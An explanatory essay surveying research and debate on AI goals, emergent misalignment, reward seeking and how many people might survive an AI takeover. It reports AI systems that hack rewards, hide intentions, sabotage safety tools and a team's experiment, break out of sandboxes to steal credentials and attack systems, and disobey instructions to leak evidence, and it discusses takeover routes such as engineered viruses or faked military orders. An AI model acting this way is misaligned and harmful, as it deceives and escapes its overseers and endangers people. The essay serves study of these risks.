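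Later experiments found the same effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models broadly misaligned. A very small change to a model's weights was enough. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

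*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that the amount of misalignment varies between questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would produce it. This suggests that the training brings out tendencies the model already had.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think of a language model as something like an author who has learned to write many characters. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on insecure code makes the assistant more like a malicious character, who also gives malicious answers to other questions. If the user explicitly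 asks for insecure code during training, writing it isn't a sign of malice, and the broad misalignment does not appear.

Some evidence for this comes from the models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4o in which one pattern of activity was found to largely control emergent misalignment. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

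Emergent misalignment looks more like hostility than indifference. An AI whose goal was to enslave people would have a reason to keep them alive, unlike one whose goal was to calculate digits of pi. But the experiments mostly measure models' answers to questions and do not show that a model would carry out the plans it describes. The researchers also produced the hostility deliberately, using training data that a careful developer would try to exclude.

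Even goals that seem indifferent to people can be imitated from human writing. In a test described by Marks and colleagues, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by saying that its goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it drew on stories about AI takeover, because its post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. If models copy such stories, the way people write about AI could influence whether AI systems are hostile. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to the pre-training data made the finished assistant more malign, and adding descriptions of benign behaviour made it less so.

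### Models that pursue reward

Reinforcement learning can also produce goals that have little to do with human characters. A model may learn to get high scores by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else such a model learns. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a pre-trained model hints on manipulating its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to.

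According to the title of The Decoder's article, strict instructions not to cheat made the sabotage and lying more likely. The persona model can explain this, because a character who cheats after being told not to is probably worse in other ways than one who cheats with permission.

A model could also pursue reward without becoming malicious. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested how far models do what they think the grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. They then measured how much more often the model used a style when taught that the grader favoured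 it than when taught that the other authority did.

The researchers repeated the test at several stages of reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the test set two other authorities against each other, the model's preference stayed near zero. In one example, a late version of a model answered 4 to a request for a random odd number that came with stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

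In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme case at Anthropic by training a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it did so even after describing the target as real. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

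Of these experiments, this one comes closest to producing the indifferent AI that the orthogonality argument describes. The model harmed others when that helped it score well, but it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. It treated other people's interests as unimportant and showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone as an end in itself.

The results only partly support instrumental convergence. The model acquired access and credentials because they were useful, but Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current task. This fits Bostrom's argument, in which an agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. An AI that cares about nothing after its current task has little reason to take over the world. A more capable system that wanted high scores for as long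 as possible would have a reason to seize control of the grading process and remove anyone who might interfere. Most people would then die for the same reasons as in the pi example. The outcome could differ if the reward came from human approval, since the system might then need living people to approve of it.

### Preferences about people

Some researchers have tried to measure models' values directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's choices between many outcomes fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. The paper found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

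These preferences include people, although not equally. The best-known result is that GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones, with several other nationalities in between. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a blog post by Arctotherium, summarises this result and applies a similar method to newer models. The ratios move much closer to one when models reason before answering, so the original figures may reflect quick forced choices more than what a model would do after thinking. In either case, a system that puts a positive value on human lives is not indifferent to them. If the unequal values were real, one person's expected welfare under such a system could be much higher than another's.

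Marks and colleagues report another test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the result of a coin toss. The model would get a task it liked, a simple probability calculation, if the coin landed heads, and a task it disliked, helping to poison a city's water supply, if it landed tails. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. In many variants of the test, it gave the outcome it preferred a higher probability, while the same model before post-training usually gave each side about 50%. Post-training had apparently given the model a preference against mass harm that influenced even its predictions.

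An AI that cares about others can still be misaligned. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from several companies in simulated jobs and looked for cases where the models acted against instructions. In one scenario, a model working on AI research learned that its team planned to remove another model's ability to report on its own internal states. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the team's experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it did in 11 of them. Nine other models interfered openly in at least a quarter of their runs. In another scenario, a company founder was hiding a payment from investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes helped him, but in one run it sent the evidence to a lawyer and warned the investors after he told it to stop.

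In these cases, the models disobeyed people partly out of apparent concern for someone's interests. An AI like this might take control to protect people and then treat them well, but it might also be mistaken about what is good for them. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce misbehaviour, so their figures do not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

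### Evidence about more capable systems

All these results come from models much less powerful than an AI that could take over the world. How well they apply to such an AI depends partly on whether its goals still come from human characters. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think its goals might. First, models already know how to imitate people pursuing goals, and training can reuse this ability more easily than create a new one. Second, Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona model becoming less useful in 2025, although developers did much more post-training that year than before.

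They also accept that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could weaken it. Programs that learned chess and Go entirely through reinforcement learning became better than any human without imitating human players, so their goals did not come from human characters. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during training, and they expect it to keep growing as companies use more reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says, in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. If these trends continue, more capable systems may be more indifferent to people than present ones.

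Reward-seeking also makes it harder to trust evidence that models care about people. A model that only pursues a high score will act kindly whenever it predicts that a grader will reward kindness. Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 was much more likely to keep promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed that their model was misaligned.

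Developers cannot yet precisely control an AI's goals or character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes shaping the character of the company's models as "more of an art than a science". Bostrom's argument implies that once a system is powerful enough to resist changes to its goals, it will usually try to keep whatever goals it has at that point. A training method that usually produces kind systems could therefore still lead to a bad outcome if it fails once with a system that nobody can correct.

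These experiments are evidence against treating indifference as the only serious possibility, but they cannot establish how likely a future AI is to be indifferent, benevolent or hostile.

### How goals that concern people affect the calculation

An AI whose goals concern people has a reason to keep them alive, so such goals raise the chance of both good survival and survival that is worse than death. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. In it, indifferent AI systems kill everyone, favourable ones give everyone 1,400 good years, and harmful ones give everyone 1,400 bad years at a severity ratio of 10. Harmful systems include those that aim to help people but get something important wrong.

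| Indifferent | Favourable | Harmful | Expected welfare given a takeover (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 12.6 |
| 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% | −49 |
| 60% | 38% | 2% | 252 |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | −980 |

Expected welfare is positive in the first and third rows, where favourable goals are 19 times as likely as harmful ones, and negative in the other two, where they are only three times as likely. It is zero when the ratio is 10 to 1, the same as the severity ratio. At a given ratio, a lower chance of indifference moves expected welfare further from zero without changing its sign. Someone who comes to believe that AI systems will have human-like goals should therefore think that more is at stake for each person, but need not become more optimistic or more pessimistic.

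Even if a person's expected welfare after a takeover were negative, their expected welfare once advanced AI is built could still be positive. If the chance of a takeover is 20% and everyone otherwise gets 1,400 good years, takeovers would have to average less than −5,600 QALYs per person to outweigh the good futures. At a severity ratio of 10, harmful goals would have to be behind more than 40% of takeovers, even if none of the others went well for people. At a ratio of 100, the threshold would be 4%.

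## How likely people are to survive an AI takeover

A person's welfare after an AI takeover can be negative only if they survive it, so the case for negative expected welfare depends on some people surviving. Estimates of how many would survive range from almost nobody to about half. Most of the disagreement is about whether a misaligned AI would spend a tiny share of its resources on keeping people alive.

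### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

He agrees with more pessimistic writers that an AI with all the power and no reason to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. His estimate is lower than theirs because he thinks AI systems would often have such a reason. He considers three ways in which people could die:

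- **The takeover itself.** Killing many people might help an AI win power or keep it, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many.
- **Industrial expansion.** An AI building as fast as possible might boil the oceans or dismantle the Earth for material.
- **Active motives.** An AI might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

Greenblatt focuses mostly on the second cause. To spare people, an AI would have to slow its expansion while it moved them into shelters or avoided wrecking the environment. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. An AI that could eventually use the resources of many galaxies would lose well under a billionth of them from this delay. If it kept people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains), it might lose closer to a trillionth.

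Even a very weak wish to keep people alive could be enough for an AI to spare them. The AI might care slightly about people itself, or others might reward it for sparing them. Those others could be aliens it meets later, or agents it never meets but deals with through acausal trade. In acausal trade, two parties who cannot communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons.

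An AI that only weakly wanted to keep people alive might still save no one. An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay a large loss. Several AI systems racing each other might be unable to agree to slow down. Or an AI might never get round to saving people, just as human organisations rarely do a good job of tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work.

Greenblatt's numbers for industrial expansion go as follows:

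1. There is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive.
2. There is a 20% chance that a small motivation is not enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70% that a small motivation exists and suffices.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motivation, which would overcome most of the obstacles. This lowers the 20% in the previous step to about 15%.
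4. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly at all, which improves people's chances a little more.

He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

A weak wish to spare people does little against the other two causes, because in those cases killing people could be worth far more to the AI than a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average if expansion does not cause extinction. He considers active motives to kill people unlikely. Training data is full of people, so an AI could end up with odd preferences about them, but he thinks it would probably settle on something less specific after reflection.

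| Cause | Chance of extinction given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Active motives | 4% |
| Total | about 25% |

In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the total to about 50%.

### What Greenblatt counts as death

These totals have a serious drawback for estimating expected welfare because they count some people who go on living as dead. In a footnote, Greenblatt includes in "death" cases where an AI changes someone without their informed consent in a way that they would consider as bad as death or worse. The term also covers an AI uploading someone who would object to it on reflection, including someone who objects because of what happens to them afterwards. Consensual uploads do not count as death.

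Greenblatt's 50% includes both deaths and lives worse than death. That is sensible for estimating how many people a takeover would destroy, but he gives no separate number for the second group. He adds in another footnote that living people could face other outcomes as bad as death or worse, so being a survivor in his estimate does not guarantee a good life.

Even a small group of people who survive in a state worse than death could make expected welfare negative. Suppose that one in fifty of the people Greenblatt counts as dead actually survives in such a state, which is 1% of everyone, and that the 50% counted as survivors all live well. If both groups live equally long, expected welfare given a takeover is negative only at a severity ratio above 50. If the AI instead lets the ordinary survivors live another 40 years and keeps the others alive for 1,400, the threshold falls to about 1.4.

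People also disagree about which fates count as survival. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expected many people, especially religious people who hope their souls will live on, to find being uploaded more frightening than dying. Greenblatt thought that counting all uploads without informed consent as deaths would barely change his estimates, since keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources than uploading them.

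### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, gives the opposing case in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that an AI could mine asteroids and still use the Earth's resources. Plants and animals contain energy, and he expects an indifferent AI to collect it as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. Even if the AI left them alone, the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the Sun to capture its output. He also thinks an AI would kill people to stop them building a rival superintelligence.

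Soares compares people to horses. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and the rest survive mostly because some people like them. An AI would likewise spare people if it liked having them around. But he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

Paul Christiano replied that a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the chance is more like 50% than 99%. He estimated that killing people could gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources. He argued that even a slight preference for or against people would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on animals and on gods they doubt exist.

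Christiano also objected to Soares's confidence about how an advanced AI would think. He saw many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and he knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that ruled them out. He could imagine putting the chance of such caring as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Christiano still expected many deaths, for different reasons. AI systems at war with each other might need to grab resources quickly, because getting them a few days earlier can decide a war even if it hardly changes the total amount available. A weak AI might kill people to win a conflict with them. An AI might also have a particular use for the Earth, or dislike people. He thought each of these was more likely than an AI killing everyone because it did not care about them at all.

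In his replies, Soares narrowed the dispute by saying that his post was about an AI that is utterly indifferent to humans. He did not claim to be highly confident that humanity would be denied even a small future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, and he counted that as killing people. Christiano's argument that sparing humans would take few resources does not resolve this objection, because an AI that prefers the imitation has no reason to spend even those resources on the original.

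Another participant responded to Soares's worry about a second superintelligence by arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person and still use only a small share of its total resources. This makes fear of rivals a weak reason for a secure AI to kill people, although it could be a strong one for an AI still fighting for control.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted much of his reasoning but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little. The commenter estimated about a 1% chance that it would do so because of preferences acquired in training, 1% because of trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5–10% because of trade with aliens. The commenter argued that developers who could make an AI keep caring about people once it became superintelligent would probably have prevented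 the takeover.

Using that figure in Greenblatt's calculation lowers the chance of a small motivation from 85% to 12.5%. If such a motivation suffices four times in five, only about 10% of takeovers spare people for this reason. Nearly all the rest end in extinction, except those by AI systems that do not want to expand.

An AI system could care about people somewhat and still want power more, which weakens the commenter's argument. The experiments described earlier found that language models already show preferences about human lives, and these models also misbehave. But a much more capable system might not keep this preference, or the preference might no longer be for people as they are.

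### What a small preference would buy

Other commenters questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. One compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who just buys peaches rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but still give them up for one more galaxy. A billionth of everything could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

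A different commenter roughly estimated, from how much matter could compute, what an AI would give up by keeping people. The material needed to keep one person comfortable for one second could instead do as much calculation as all existing computers would do in about 3 billion years. An AI that cared about absolute amounts of computation would therefore see itself as giving up an enormous amount to keep people.

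Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a fixed share of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of all matter would not spare anyone. But he thought that people often have other kinds of motive, and that few would kill everyone on a planet of aliens to gain another galaxy. One critic called this a habit of human minds that a superintelligence is unlikely to share, because applying it generally would damage many of the AI's abilities.

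If small preferences do count, so do small preferences that are harmful or strange. An AI with a slight wish for beauty, economic growth or intelligent life might use the Earth to satisfy it in a way that killed everyone. An AI with a weak wish for human company might settle for a substitute that takes fewer resources, as a person might keep a soft toy instead of a pet. Greenblatt's estimate covers some of this by allowing for active motives, but only 8% of takeovers in it involve many deaths from that cause.

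Trade with aliens might not keep people alive either. An alien buyer might want a frozen copy of humanity to study, and would pay nothing extra for people to go on living. Storing copies would also let an AI sell to many kinds of buyer later. One commenter therefore put the chance that trade saves people from something like death below 50%, and the chance that the AI's own kindness does so at no more than about 25%. Greenblatt agreed that copies nobody ever runs are as good as dead, but expected an AI that had made copies to run some of them if it had any motive to, because doing so would take so few resources.

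During this discussion he became somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give it sufficient incentive, if it cared about such trade, at about 75%. He raised the chance that expansion kills most people, or does something similarly bad to them, from 25% to about 35%. Earlier, in the discussion of Soares's post, he had lowered his chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people from 50% to about 20%. Such large changes by one person, using much the same arguments, suggest that his 50% for expected deaths is only a rough guide.

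### Deaths during the takeover

An AI that would spare people once it was secure might still kill them while taking power. Several commenters thought Greenblatt had underestimated this risk. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would be vulnerable to sabotage, missile attacks and rival AI systems. Once robots could maintain its power supply and factories, it might remove most of these threats at once by killing people with an engineered virus.

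Greenblatt's main evidence on the other side was that human coups usually kill few people, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. Commenters pointed out that the comparison is weak in one respect, because coup leaders want a population to rule and an economy to run, whereas an AI with enough robots needs neither. His second argument, which is better, is that an AI in a slow takeover gains influence while people still trust it, so killing many of them early would provoke a stronger response. By the time it could kill everyone safely, it might gain almost nothing by doing so.

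One commenter suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war, perhaps by faking messages from military commanders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than 25% of people, and the commenter accepted that his own figures were probably out of date.

The number of AI systems also matters, because the more rogue systems there are in different situations, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass killing. Greenblatt thinks this could substantially raise the number of deaths. A violent takeover by a weak AI can be worse for humanity than a peaceful takeover by a strong one, yet expose fewer people to lives worse than death because fewer survive.

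### Outcomes at the extremes

John Clark Levin expects a takeover to tend towards either very few deaths or almost total extinction. He argues that people faced with boiling oceans would fight back, which would give an AI a reason to exterminate them even if it had none at first. Defences such as armies, hospitals and power grids also tend to limit the damage until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly.

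He also compares a takeover with an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share, because only a narrow range of impacts does that. An AI powerful enough to kill half of humanity could probably kill all of it many times over. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh what it would gain and lose as carefully as Greenblatt's argument requires, since current systems often misbehave when in confused or malicious states.

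The argument about resistance is persuasive for an AI that destroys people's surroundings while they can still fight. It matters less if the AI has already disarmed everyone and has shelters ready. The airliner comparison also leaves out the possibility that an AI, unlike a falling aircraft, could choose to spare people.

Levin estimates a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny fraction live on in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all the futures he considers, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

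The 89% follows if the first two outcomes are the takeovers and the second kills half of people on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. On that reading, Levin gives almost no weight to a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive, which Greenblatt takes seriously. Levin also puts people kept in zoo-like conditions in the same category as extinction. There would be very few of them, but their lives could be good or bad, and they would be part of the small group whose welfare after a takeover is not zero.

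A person's chance of surviving a takeover depends mainly on the average number of deaths, and is not directly affected by whether death tolls cluster at the extremes. For example, a takeover certain to kill half of people, chosen at random, gives each person the same 50% chance of surviving as one that is equally likely to kill everyone or nobody.

The next table shows how much. It assumes a 20% chance of takeover, 1,400 good years for each person if there is no takeover, equal lifespans for all survivors, and bad lives for one survivor in ten. These assumptions are invented. The first two survival rates come from Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates of expected deaths.

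| Share of people who survive a takeover | Severity ratio above which advanced AI makes expected welfare negative |
|---|---|
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 89 |
| 11% (Levin) | about 370 |
| 1% | about 4,000 |

Given that a takeover has happened, the threshold is 9 in every row.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys gather the views of far more people than these debates do, but in much less detail. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity.

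The five possible outcomes were "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The researchers' median probability was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%. Most respondents (64%) gave some chance to both extremes.

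The bottom category doesn't distinguish extinction from a future in which people survive in conditions worse than death, so anyone who feared such a future would have had to group it with extinction. Grace and colleagues think most respondents had extinction or a similar loss of power in mind, because their answers were close to the answers to a separate question about those outcomes.

That separate question has become the best-known part of the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes it as asking for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts carried out its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report,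 gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in a December 2024 survey with the same median, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

Permanent disempowerment could mean a comfortable life under AI rule, a short and poor one, or a long life worse than death. Each of these would affect a person's expected welfare very differently, and so would extinction. Portfolio stresses that the probability the researchers gave was not for extinction alone.

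People often retell the survey result as a chance of extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". If, for illustration, the whole 10% were AI takeover and Greenblatt's estimates were right, the chance of extinction would be 2.5%, and a person's chance of dying in a takeover would be 5%. The person would also have a 5% chance of surviving a takeover, but the survey has no information about what their life would be like.

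There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Only 10% of the people invited to the latest survey responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, are probably underrepresented. Grace argues in *FAQ* that worried researchers have not inflated the results much. In 2023, people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. She still regards the answers as rough estimates rather than reliable forecasts.

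Answers can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees' median answer to a slightly different version of the question was between 40% and 60%, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models the same question. Because such models learn from human writing, their agreement with the researchers' median provides little independent evidence.

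### Other experts and forecasters

Individual researchers are sometimes more precise. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. In the same week, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano's statement is about who holds power, so it is compatible with his earlier view that many people might survive.

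Soares told Scripps News that he still thinks the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Her objection applies equally to confident predictions that people would survive.

Forecasting researchers try to deal with this problem by asking narrower questions and checking the answers later. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues that asked about extinction alone. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Superforecasters have an exceptional record of predicting world events. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence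 research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Their skill has persisted over several years of geopolitical forecasting, but nobody has been able to test it on events like an AI takeover.

Subtracting these extinction figures from the AI Impacts results would not reliably give the chance of disempowerment with survivors. The two groups of respondents were different, and only one question had a deadline, so either of these could explain the difference between their answers.

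The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late spring 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article. A takeover that left nearly everyone alive in terrible conditions would not meet that definition.

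The institute has had problems with wording before. In one question, the panel's experts predicted how many of their fellow panellists would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities and corrected this after criticism. In an earlier survey, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds of one in some number, with examples of rare events, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Answers about kinds of survival could vary even more with the wording, because extinction is a simpler outcome.

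*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has little bearing on whether people would survive an AI takeover. It reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the five years to 2030, then revised their answers after seeing each other's anonymous reasoning. The experts gave AI misalignment a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as usual, and 9% if they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

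An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly severe harm to things like democracy. A disaster that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. The scale had no level for extinction or for survival worse than death.

### The missing probability

None of these surveys included a question about the chance that a person would survive in a state worse than death, and neither Greenblatt nor Levin estimates it. Greenblatt mentions one way it could happen, in which an AI harms people to carry out a threat against someone else, but he does not estimate how likely that is. Gooen's model does include a figure for the chance of surviving in such a state, but he had little evidence for it.

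The survey results don't show how much of the probability of extremely bad outcomes is extinction and how much is worse-than-death survival, and expected welfare depends on that split. Suppose someone adopts the 2023 medians of 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones, assumes equal lifespans and ignores the three outcomes in between. If all of the 5% is extinction, their expected welfare is positive at any severity ratio. It is negative at ratios above 20 if a tenth of the 5% is worse-than-death survival, and at ratios above 2 if all of it is.

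## How survivors could come to have lives worse than death

Estimating the chance of surviving in a state worse than death requires asking how an AI could cause such a state. People's answers depend mostly on why they think anyone would still be alive. The comments on Gooen's *Critique my model* contain a short version of this dispute.

The commenter there who expected survivors to be mostly unhappy was imagining a random choice among all the environments that keep humans alive. Gooen agreed that almost all of those environments would be unhappy, but he did not think an AI would choose at random. He saw hardly any reason to keep people alive once machines can do everything better, except for people's own enjoyment, or perhaps to use them in negotiations around the time AGI arrives.

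### Why an AI would keep people alive

Both could be right about different survivors. An AI that keeps people for their own sake has a reason to make their lives good. An AI that keeps them for some other purpose will care about their welfare only if it affects that purpose. If the AI leaves some people alone in a damaged world, the commenter's random choice is a fair description of their prospects.

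The overall share of survivors who fare badly is therefore an average over the reasons for survival. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Why the person is alive | Chance of a bad life | Share of survivors, Gooen's view | Share of survivors, a gloomier view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI wants them to do well | 2% | 80% | 50% |
| The AI wants them for something else | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| The AI left them alone | 80% | 5% | 20% |

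On Gooen's view, about 13% of survivors fare badly. If all survivors live equally long, expected welfare given a takeover is then negative at severity ratios above 6.6. On the gloomier view, 32% fare badly and the threshold is 2.1. Even if most survivors are alive because an AI wants them to be happy, the others can make expected welfare negative.

Gooen supported his view by comparing people with animals. He wrote that humans may be making animals' lives worse now, but that in the long run they will have better ways of getting food and will either kill all the animals or keep some in zoos, museums and protected lands. The comparison supports him only in part, because people keep zoo animals mostly for visitors, research and conservation, and how well the animals live depends on how much their keepers know and care.

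*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, gives a better argument for the same conclusion. An AI with a large enough advantage over people could secure their survival, and whatever flourishing their share of resources allowed, with machinery that used only a fraction of that share. The AI would have to care enough not to let people die out. The essay compares this with how people would probably feel about letting an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses disappear.

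An AI could want people alive without wanting them to be happy. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to people and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, so it slows its expansion to spare them. But it never gives them a star, since it gets 100 times as many points by using the star itself. The commenter thought these people would plausibly be happy, but the AI's points don't depend on whether they are.

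In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) suggest that a future optimised for what people value is more likely than one optimised for the opposite, because people want the future to be good and nobody wants it to be bad for its own sake. But they also say that many things must go right for a good outcome, and a single failure can be enough to spoil it. They call this the Anna Karenina principle, after the novel's opening line about happy and unhappy families.

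According to Sotala and Gloor, a superintelligence could cause suffering by building workers that feel pain, running simulations of conscious beings or pursuing a flawed version of human values. It could also prevent suffering that comes from badly designed incentives or human cruelty. The workers and simulated beings would mostly be new minds, so their suffering would affect the total amount of suffering more than the welfare of a person alive today. Flawed values, badly designed incentives and human cruelty could affect that person directly.

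A route to a bad life that is a tenth as likely as another can still lower a person's expected welfare more if the bad life it leads to lasts a hundred times as long.

### Keeping people because they are useful

People can give the members of a group bad lives without disliking them, as they do with farmed animals. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Technological progress made factory farming possible, and farmers adopted it because it raised production. Sotala and Gloor also mention the transatlantic slave trade, in which better ships enabled traders to send close to 12 million Africans into slavery.

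An AI would treat people similarly if they could produce something it wanted using fewer resources than machines, and if treating them well would reduce production. The first condition seems unlikely to hold for long, because a person needs food, space and years of training, whereas an AI can copy a trained machine worker.

Sotala and Gloor discuss a reply along these lines by West, who argues that people who tolerate cruelty are generally "not evil, just lazy". The desire for efficiency now causes suffering in factory farms, but it could end that suffering if growing meat from cells became more efficient. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour by being more efficient. West accepts that massive suffering could still occur in future, because the most efficient way of doing something can also be cruel.

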